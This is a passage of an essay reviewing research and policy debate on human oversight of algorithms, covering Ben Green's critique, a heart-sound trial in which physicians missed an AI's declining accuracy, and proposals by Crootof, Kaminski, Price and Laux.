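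In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on abilities people do not have. The policies expect officials to notice and override an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that people do this badly. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and by letting agencies and developers shift the blame for its errors to the officials who were supposed to catch them.

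The trial with heart sounds supports Green. Most of the physicians did not notice that the AI was failing, although they had relevant training, their own recorded answers and no time pressure. Once the AI became less reliable, physicians using it were right more often than the AI was, but less often than when they worked without it. For patients, physician oversight would therefore be better than the AI alone, but switching the AI off would be better still. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who had evidence of their own, are a more encouraging example of oversight.

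In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also be needed to give reasons for a decision, treat those affected with dignity, or answer for the result. They argue that lawmakers should specify which of these they want and regulate the person and the machine as one system. This partly answers Green, because an official who is bad at spotting errors might still listen to a family and explain a decision to them. But she could hardly give good reasons for a decision she had merely approved.

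Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can compensate for this. Democracies do not assume that officials are wise or honest, so they limit officials' terms, make them justify their decisions and let courts review those decisions. Laux would apply similar safeguards to the people who oversee AI. These could catch an overseer who approves everything, but they would not give overseers the time or evidence to judge better.

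Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. A hospital could produce such evidence by repeating the heart-sound trial with its own staff and software. If the doctors failed to notice the AI's decline, the hospital could decide not to use it, or have a separate team monitor its accuracy across thousands of patients. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than a doctor at the bedside. Monitoring would make the system safer to rely on, but a doctor who approved its recommendations without thinking would exercise no more judgement than before.
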